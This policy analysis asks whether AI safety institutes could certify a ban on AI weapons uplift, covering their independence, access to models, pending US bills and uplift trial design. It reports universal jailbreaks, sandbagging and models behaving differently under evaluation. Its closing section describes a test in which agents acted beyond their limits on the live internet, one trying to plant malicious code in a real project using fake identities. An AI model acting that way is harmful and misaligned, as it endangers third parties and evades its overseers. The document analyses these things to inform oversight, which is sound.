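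CAISI's duties are a bigger problem for a certifier than its name. Since the first renaming, in June 2025, they have included representing American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In March, NIST (2026) listed supporting the spread of AI through the American economy as the first of the centre's focus areas. Under an uplift ban, the same staff would ask foreign governments to trust their findings on American models while lobbying those governments to regulate the models less.

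The news site The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. If so, the White House was already involved in running CAISI around the time that Burns lost the job, and well before the June halt.

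The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former officials, CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An informal arrangement is in some ways worse than a formal transfer, because it leaves no order for Congress, a court or a foreign government to read.

Cairncross left less than two weeks later. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) reports that officials gave conflicting accounts of whether he left amicably or the president's chief of staff pushed him out. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is his acting replacement. If the reported plan stands, CAISI, which itself has an acting director, will answer in part to another acting official.

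### Political control or a promotion?

Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press also reports a more favourable view, that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

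The favourable view deserves some weight. CAISI is a small unit at the bottom of a large department, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. Its findings will have little effect if nobody near the president reads them.

However, the nuclear standards call for both access to the top of government and freedom from political pressure, and CAISI has gained only the access. The expected benefits also hadn't arrived by early November, when it still had the same small budget and no permanent director, though it was perhaps too early for them.

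There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. But CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations freely, so outsiders cannot readily check its findings against those of other testers and would be unlikely to learn of a change.

The two readings are compatible, because the same move could give CAISI more influence over American policy and less credibility abroad. CAISI needs the president's trust to be an effective adviser, but to certify compliance to other governments, including rivals, it would need them to believe that the president could not have changed its findings.

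### The bill to put CAISI into law

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, that would give CAISI a basis in statute. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly spending laws.

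Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because, he said, nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but wanted to settle the figure later to avoid endangering the bill.

In November the centre was still using the president's name for it rather than the bill's, so the bill had evidently not taken effect. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a broader draft that would combine a statute for CAISI with limits on state AI laws. That might help CAISI get its statute, but it would make a fairly uncontroversial statute depend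 on passing very controversial limits on the states.

The bill would help by making CAISI harder to abolish, but that alone would not make it independent. The debate in committee was about money and hiring. CAISI's parent, NIST, is already a statutory body with a Senate-confirmed director, yet White House officials still halted CAISI's publications.

Congress could probably protect CAISI's findings more easily than the people who produce them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a clause that shields CAISI's director from dismissal might not survive in court. A duty to publish every evaluation within a fixed number of days seems safer, because it leaves the president free to fire the director. It would still need a narrow exception for details that could help someone build a weapon.

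In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures. The bureau announces its publication dates in advance, so people would have noticed if the figures had not appeared. CAISI has no such calendar, so nobody outside government can tell when a finding is late.

### What a statute does in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, which AISI and CAISI lack. The act lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks and researching ways to evaluate AI, and allows the government to fund this work.

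However, the act only permits the science minister to operate such an institute. It does not require the minister to keep the institute open, nor does it set a term for the director or give the institute a right to publish. The minister holds the powers to investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The institute also sits within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that develops AI itself, and the act is meant as much to promote the AI industry as to regulate it. A South Korean minister who disliked a finding would have roughly the same options as a British one.

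Elsewhere the institutes mostly depend on government decisions, though they differ in how far they are from a minister:

- **Japan** passed an AI law in 2025, but it is mainly a law to promote AI and it left the institute where it was, in a public agency under the economy ministry.
- **Singapore** gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. This puts some distance between the testers and the government, which still pays for them.
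- **Canada** runs its institute from the industry department, with part of the research going through an independent research organisation.
- **France** created no new legal body. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business jointly steer a network of existing agencies and laboratories.
- **Australia** announced an institute in November 2025 and placed it in the industry department.

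Singapore's arrangement, which places the institute in a university, may be the most promising of these. University researchers usually expect to publish, and a minister who suppressed their work would have to do it through a funding contract, which would leave a written record. But a university centre has no authority over developers and cannot speak for the state.

### The scores

The table below scores AISI, CAISI and the South Korean institute against the checklist drawn from the nuclear rules. The scores reflect what law and standing arrangements guarantee, not how well each government has behaved. AISI scores barely higher than CAISI, even though AISI has had a much calmer year. A foreign government that trusts AISI more is mostly relying on the restraint of British ministers, which could change after an election or a reshuffle.

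| Part | AISI | CAISI | Korea AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Fail: a minister can redirect or close it | Fail: the bill to give it one has not taken effect | Partial: the act provides for it but does not require it |
| Budget | Fail: comes out of the department's budget | Partial: Congress names a sum for it, but only as a ceiling | Fail: the government may fund it but need not |
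| Appointment and removal | Partial: civil service rules, but no fixed term for the director | Fail: the White House removed a director within days | Fail: the act sets no term and no grounds for dismissal |
| Expertise | Partial: strong technical staff, who can move freely to teams that promote AI | Partial: its own testers, but few of them and with promotional duties | Partial: its own researchers, inside a laboratory that develops AI |
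| Power to stop | Fail | Fail | Fail: the minister holds the enforcement powers |
| Publication | Fail: publishes often, but has no right to | Fail: officials halted its model evaluations in June 2026 | Fail: the act gives it no right to publish |
| Deadline | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Internal dissent | Partial: staff can complain to the Civil Service Commission | Partial: the Commerce Department has an inspector general | Partial: state auditors can examine its parent laboratory |
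| Foreign contact | Partial: works directly with other institutes, without regular peer review | Partial: the same, but it must also resist foreign regulation | Partial: works directly with other institutes, without regular peer review |

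## What can the institutes make developers show them?

The EU AI Office can legally demand information and access from developers, but AISI and CAISI cannot. They rely on voluntary agreements, which have produced a lot of testing, some of it on models the public has never used. A certifier would need to see more than this, including things a company would much rather keep private.

### What a finding needs

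A finding that a model can't give uplift calls for different access from a finding that its safeguards work.

The easiest access to arrange is an ordinary account, which lets a tester question the model as a customer would. This is the right way to check safeguards, as long as the developer can't identify the government's accounts and treat them more strictly. But it is a poor way to check capability, because if the model refuses a hundred questions about growing a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards stopped those questions but not what the model could have answered.

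To establish that a model isn't capable of giving uplift, the tester needs a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. But the developer prepares that version, and the test results can mislead. Training a model to refuse may leave it giving vague or wrong answers about dangerous biology even with the filters off, so it looks less capable than it is.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can often recover abilities that refusal training has hidden. It lets the tester see what a customer or a thief could do with modest effort. Testing without it misses what somebody could easily turn the model into, which is a serious gap if the developer plans to publish the weights.

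A tester who has the weights can do all of this without the developer watching or setting limits. The tester can also look inside the model for signs that it performs worse when tested, and can compute a digital fingerprint of the file. With that fingerprint, a certificate can identify the exact model, and inspectors can later check whether the developer is still running it. Without the weights, the finding applies only to whatever the developer connected to the tester's account. Weights are extremely valuable to a thief, so a certifier would probably have to examine them at the developer's site or in a government facility with similar security.

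A developer's training records and internal test results can help an institute judge whether its own tests were good enough. The records might show that the developer filtered virology papers out of the training data, which would make a low biology score more believable, or that it trained a second version and never submitted it. If the developer found in its internal tests that novices did much better with the model, but the institute found no effect, the institute should suspect its own test until it can explain the difference.

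Logs of real use mainly concern safeguards, and are the best evidence of how well these hold up against people seriously trying to get round them. A certifier that sees no logs after release may not notice when the safeguards stop working. But logs contain private conversations, so the certifier would need either summaries from the developer or a way to search the logs without reading everyone's chats.

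Developers also use some models only inside the company. The ban would cover these too, and an employee or a spy could misuse one, perhaps without the safeguards that apply to customers. If an institute sees only the models that a state's companies sell, it can vouch for those models but can't certify that the state complies with the ban.

### What the agreements give

AISI relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had not yet done so for AISI. AISI now has early access to leading models, but only because developers became more willing to grant it, and they could become less willing.

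CAISI has agreements with five developers, all American or American-owned. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Their agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on testing for risks and reducing them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce secretary's directives.

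The terms of CAISI's agreements with developers are fairly generous, going by NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before release and study them afterwards. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and testing can happen in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

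So CAISI already has some of the access that matters most for judging capability. But NIST refers only in general terms to sharing information, and its announcement doesn't mention a right to fine-tune a model or to see weights, training records or usage logs. The word "frequently" also suggests that developers sometimes keep the safeguards on.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

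Executive order 14409 of 2 June created another route to the models, with security agencies in charge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, the agencies use their classified cyber test to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The firm says developers can voluntarily give 30 days of access, only to covered models, before they give those models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a very similar order that would have allowed 90 days.

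The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their errors.

The White House completed the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. A certifier would want to require this, since an early version may lack abilities that the final one has.

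The framework leaves two large gaps for an uplift ban. First, its test measures cyber abilities, so the framework might never cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology. This gap matters less if CAISI keeps testing, because CAISI's own agreements extend to biology and chemistry. The second gap, the exclusion of open models, is harder to excuse. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, so the weeks before release are the only useful time for a government to test it.

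### Is the framework voluntary?

According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. The administration cleared a broad release 12 days later.

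In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". His article is hostile to the president but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also thinks the system has relied on pressure, and that developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

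The critics seem largely right that a big American developer would find it hard to refuse. But the pressure works only when the White House chooses to apply it, and a foreign government can't see whether the White House treated a favoured company more leniently. De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out, and that developers have no set way to appeal. She also notes that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Export controls can take a model off the market but don't give testers the right to look inside it.

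### Why voluntary access fails for certification

When access is voluntary, the developer chooses which model and version the institute sees, for how long and with which safeguards. An honest institute can carefully test everything it receives and still have tested an unrepresentative sample. Companies with something to hide have the strongest reason to limit access, as do companies in a hurry, which may be more common.

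If a developer refuses all access, the institute has no finding, and outsiders can't tell whether it never saw the model, ran out of time or found something awkward. A certifier with legal powers could treat refusal as failure and withhold the certificate the developer needs to sell the model or use it internally. A voluntary body can't do this, because developers don't need its certificate to sell or use a model.

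American campaigners make a similar complaint about domestic safety. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote that the companies' transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent evaluation, including before a company uses a model internally.

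Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that it has been broad and fast. In under two years, CAISI went from two agreements to five and completed 40 evaluations. Few regulators could have completed that many while waiting for Congress to give them a statute. Companies may also show more to an agency that can't fine them. Once a law lists what they must hand over, their lawyers will read the list narrowly. The agreements can also be adapted to new kinds of model.

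This is a good argument for keeping informal cooperation alongside any law, but it is weaker as an argument about certification. NIST gives the number of evaluations but not the number of models that CAISI requested and didn't get, or never knew about. The American government may reasonably be content to learn a lot about most models, but a foreign government relying on a certificate needs to know about all of them, especially any that the developer would rather not submit.

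### What the American bills would compel

Congress is now considering compulsory alternatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October, but none of the four proposals is law.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | How the government could stop one | Main problem for a certifier |
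|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers that the government licenses | Emergency order from the Commerce secretary | No binding federal safety standard to certify against |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for release | The government does not test the models directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Order from the Commerce secretary | Most of it would start only after 18 months |
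| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that vouch for their own competence | Persuade a federal court | The government cannot set standards for evaluators or models |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan released an outline of a revision in November. The July version has the clearest published terms on access. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers must hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Emergency orders can also halt a model that a company uses only internally.

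The duty to hire a verifier applies only to a developer that, over three years, has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt. The access goes to the verifier rather than the institute, so an institute that certified American models to other governments would be vouching for a private firm's work.

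The July text's definition of catastrophic risk would suit an uplift ban well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a model's help with a CBRN or cyber weapon if that help isn't publicly available and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. In effect, the baseline is what people can get without AI, so a developer couldn't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's.

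The test that verifiers would apply is much less suitable. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains after the developer's efforts to reduce it. A very useful model could therefore pass while giving real help with weapons, which an uplift ban would forbid.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the administration's current practice into law. Such a rule would help a certifier greatly, because a developer that withheld its model from the certifier could not sell it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for a law on independent monitors inside AI companies, so that the requirement would bind every company, not only willing ones.

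The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a certifier needs. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before any internal or external use, so the tests would also cover models that are never released. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may grow too friendly with it, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant. The Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but everything else would take 18 months, a long wait when developers release new models every few months.

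Anthropic's draft would give a certifier the least. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to make its own case in federal court to block the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. Hashim does consider the draft's rules on company security better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and has suggested that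 future proposals will address some of the other complaints.

An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the most explicit list of what developers must hand over. The Energy Department could demand code, training data, weights and details of a model's architecture, according to LegisLetter's summary. The department would also have to recommend certification procedures based on its test results. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that domestic institutions of this kind would improve American credibility in international negotiations on AI. MIRI wants far stricter limits on AI than most of Congress does, but it is probably right on this point, because an American promise about American models would be easier to believe if officials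 had a legal right to examine them.

The institutes would need enough staff to use any legal powers they were given. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a compulsory federal test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the centre would have to keep pace with every frontier release. The paper argues that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover. CAISI would struggle to do this testing on its present budget.

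## Are the institutes able to measure weapons uplift?

The institutes are fairly good at measuring what a model knows and what it can do on a computer. They are far worse at measuring how much it helps a person do laboratory work, and the biological and chemical parts of a ban on AI weapons assistance depend mostly on that measurement. Researchers know how to run a study that measures this help, but it needs more people and time than a developer is likely to allow before a release.

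### Five kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes two private sets, in chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with doctorates score about 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. Models overtook the biologists in 2024, and the best now beat the expert score by up to 60%. An institute can run a question set quickly and repeat it exactly on the next model, but it measures only knowledge. A low score used to be good evidence that a model couldn't teach a novice much, but frontier models now score too high for question sets to provide that evidence.

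In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists question the model at length. They can focus on the steps where they know beginners fail, and may find a dangerous ability that no question set covers. But the results depend heavily on which specialists ask the questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that probing can prove that an ability exists but gives no stable basis for judging whether a model helps novices in general. Probing that finds no dangerous ability provides even less evidence about the model.

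In agent tasks, testers give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work alone. This method suits cyber best, because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. If a model can do the whole job alone, testers don't need a separate trial to show that it would help a beginner.

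Controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift as defined, p₁ − p₀. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, then compare how they do. Cheaper trials assess only written work. In one such trial, AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one novice in ten could write one without AI, about one in three could with AI.

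Supervised laboratory trials are the most realistic tests and the slowest. Novices do physical work on a harmless stand-in that needs similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a harmless task with common bacteria. It warns that such studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run. No trial can ethically include making a weapon, so experts must still judge what the results imply for real weapons work.

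### What the trials have found

AI greatly improves novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a range of hard problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. People with AI were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did even better, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

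Results in the laboratory have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public laboratory trial, randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on a series of harmless tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did get further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

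*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and finds that many novices failed for reasons other than a lack of hands-on skill, which some people thought the trial had confirmed as the real barrier to misuse. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials for one of the tasks, 31 went wrong on choices they could have made entirely at a computer, and the models had frequently given bad advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 succeeded at the bench. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's main result therefore applies to models that no certifier would now be asked about, and a repeat with current models could well find more uplift.

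AISI also reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success. Both results may be right for the models and tasks they tested, but a foreign government can't properly weigh AISI's result without the numbers behind it.

The broadest trial, by Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covers all four CBRN fields. The researchers had 527 non-experts write plans with or without an unreleased frontier model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which came from AI users. The researchers decided in advance to count a difference as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for people who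 used it to improve an existing plan.

Only the radiological plans crossed that threshold. Amazon's team then changed the model's training and filters, and the model fell below the threshold on a retest. A certifier would follow a similar procedure, but here the company ran it for itself. The main weakness is that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are educated guesses about what would work.

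*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. The trial tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, and most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. RAND published the results in late May 2026, nearly two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that finished AISI's 32-step attack without human help. Trials on people may already be too slow to be the main evidence of cyber uplift.

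*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies, and recommends reporting them separately for each kind of user. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but even a small gain could matter more when they have specialists and equipment. The trials above recruited mostly novices. A certificate based on them would not show how much the model helps a trained biologist, so the treaty would have to specify which users' uplift counts.

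### How many people a finding needs

Suppose an institute gives a model to 50 novices and none of them succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 50 fail is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

If an institute tests about 50 novices and all of them fail, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such people would succeed. This is because, if the true success rate were 6%, there would be about a 5% chance that all 50 would fail. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of people tested, so lowering it to 1% requires about 300 novices, all of whom must fail.

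That covers only p₁, and measuring uplift also requires a comparison group. A trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

A certifier has a harder job than this, because it has to show that uplift is absent. A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that, because small trials often miss real differences. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and the model adds nothing, an institute needs about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the model adds less than five percentage points to the success rate.

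| What the institute wants to show | People it needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6% succeed with the model | 50, all of whom fail |
| Fewer than 1% succeed with the model | About 300, all of whom fail |
| The model raises success from 5% to 15% | About 140 in each group |
| The model adds less than 5 points to a 5% success rate | About 235 in each group |

Some developers run trials with far fewer participants. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an uplift trial with 20 people. Eight of the ten people in one group and nine of the ten in the other scored zero, and the difference was not significant. If each participant either succeeds or fails, a trial of that size would miss an increase in the success rate from 10% to 50% about seven times in ten. Beam is an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it if a better trial later finds uplift.

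Hong and colleagues ran a much bigger trial and still had too few people. About 75 people per group would have been enough if, as they expected, 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group had succeeded. So few succeeded in either group that, by their estimate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their results can't rule out a doubling of the success rate or, by a rough calculation from the same counts, a rise of about seven percentage points. If a treaty had set its threshold at a rise of five points, or at a doubling, the largest public laboratory trial would not have supported a finding of no uplift.

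### Thirty days

A laboratory trial would take longer than the 30 days of access that the June executive order allows. The novices in Hong's trial spent 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks, and the paper came out six months later. Gupta and colleagues had to invite more than 7,000 people to recruit 527.

Money is also a constraint. Testing one model in one field with 280 people on Hong's timetable would take nearly 44,000 hours of their work. At $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $1.1 million, more than a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget.

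An institute can run question sets, expert probing and agent tasks in 30 days. It could perhaps add a short written trial if it had already recruited the participants. A standing panel of volunteers would save time, but people who take part repeatedly stop being novices.

An institute outside the developer's home country isn't guaranteed even the 30 days. In September the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A delay that long would take up more than half of a 30-day review.

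An institute could get round this problem by running a large laboratory trial once or twice a year and using it to calibrate the quick tests. If a new model scored no higher on the quick tests than a model that gave little uplift in the trial, the institute could reasonably clear it. This would work well for middling models but fail for the most capable ones, since they would score higher than any model in the last trial.

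A treaty could also shift the burden of proof to developers by presuming that any model scoring above experts on the quick tests exceeds the threshold until a proper trial shows otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to submit models early and pay for bigger trials. But based on AISI's results, nearly every frontier model would initially be presumed to exceed the threshold, and the developers' governments would strongly oppose that.

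### Safeguards are a separate test

In a capability test, testers try to draw out everything a model can do, whereas in a safeguard test they try to break through the protections on the version that customers get. A failure to break through is stronger evidence that the protections work if the testers were persistent.

A trial that tests a model's capability and its safeguards together is hard to interpret. In the RAND cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to make three or more follow-up attempts. The small uplift might reflect weak models or effective safeguards, and each case would need a different certificate.

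In every system it has tested, AISI has found what it calls a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Answers obtained this way are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Taken literally, this means that AISI could not have certified, based on safeguards alone, that any of those systems gave no uplift.

Safeguards can still make misuse much harder. AISI compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a working attack on the earlier system. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new kind of attack, and a novice would probably need far longer.

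So a treaty would do better to require that safeguards take a minimum effort to break, such as a set number of hours of expert work, than to demand safeguards that nobody can break. A finding that a model meets this minimum would expire quickly, because once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it without the seven hours of work. AISI found that attacks on models with downloadable weights were very fast, so the minimum would rule out most of these models unless tests showed they weren't capable enough to help with weapons.

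### Models that recognise a test

A language model could give poor answers whenever a conversation looks like a weapons test, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen did something similar for years, selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in subtle ways when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that sandbagged without being told to. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. AISI's detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a more complex task, and they may also miss a model that doesn't write down its reasoning.

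If a model can recognise a test, a low score may mean that it lacks the ability or that it has the ability and didn't show it. High scores don't raise this doubt, because a model can't fake knowledge it doesn't have. A certifier would therefore have to clear models using low scores, which are the less reliable results.

A developer that knew roughly what the certifier's questions looked like could also cheat by training its model to do badly on them. Institutes keep their question sets private partly to prevent this, which makes it harder for other governments to check whether the questions are any good.

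### Money, staff and effort

CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget and, ABC News reports, has lost staff. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which matters because agent tasks can use a lot of it.

Both institutes compete for staff with the companies they test. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector. CAISI has a harder time, since ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, far less than a leading developer pays an experienced researcher.

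Testers who work with secret weapons information need a security clearance, which further limits the number of candidates. Getting a clearance can take many months, and governments usually reserve the higher levels for their own citizens. AI research teams are very international, so many of the best candidates don't qualify. CAISI draws on specialists from other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS, according to NIST.

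CAISI's published evaluations rely on the cheaper kinds of test. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks and tried a common jailbreak on them. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. This was useful evidence about safeguards, but CAISI did not measure how much either country's models would help a person build a weapon. It does not appear to have published any controlled trial of its own.

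Smaller institutes have even less money. Canada, for example, gave its institute C$50 million over five years. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes already use. Inspect lets a small team run question sets and agent tasks competently. Most of these institutes probably couldn't run large trials with human participants unless several of them shared the cost or hired an outside contractor, as AISI did with RAND.

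An institute's resources also affect its results, because testers who put in more work find more ability. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as much computing to match an earlier score. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build special tools or run them for as long as possible.

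A poorly funded or lazy institute will tend to find less uplift, so a government that wanted its leading AI company cleared could underfund the testers and publish their honest results. To judge those results, foreign governments would need to know how many hours the testers spent, how much computing they used and what tools they gave the model.

### When AISI's own test got out

In July 2026 AISI lost control of a hacking test that it ran 122 times with AI agents using several models. AISI reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running without its cyber filters, took the other two.

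In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to help get it approved. The project's developer rejected the code. AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity ran from 25 to 28 July, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. So the agents were apparently active for up to three days before anybody noticed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

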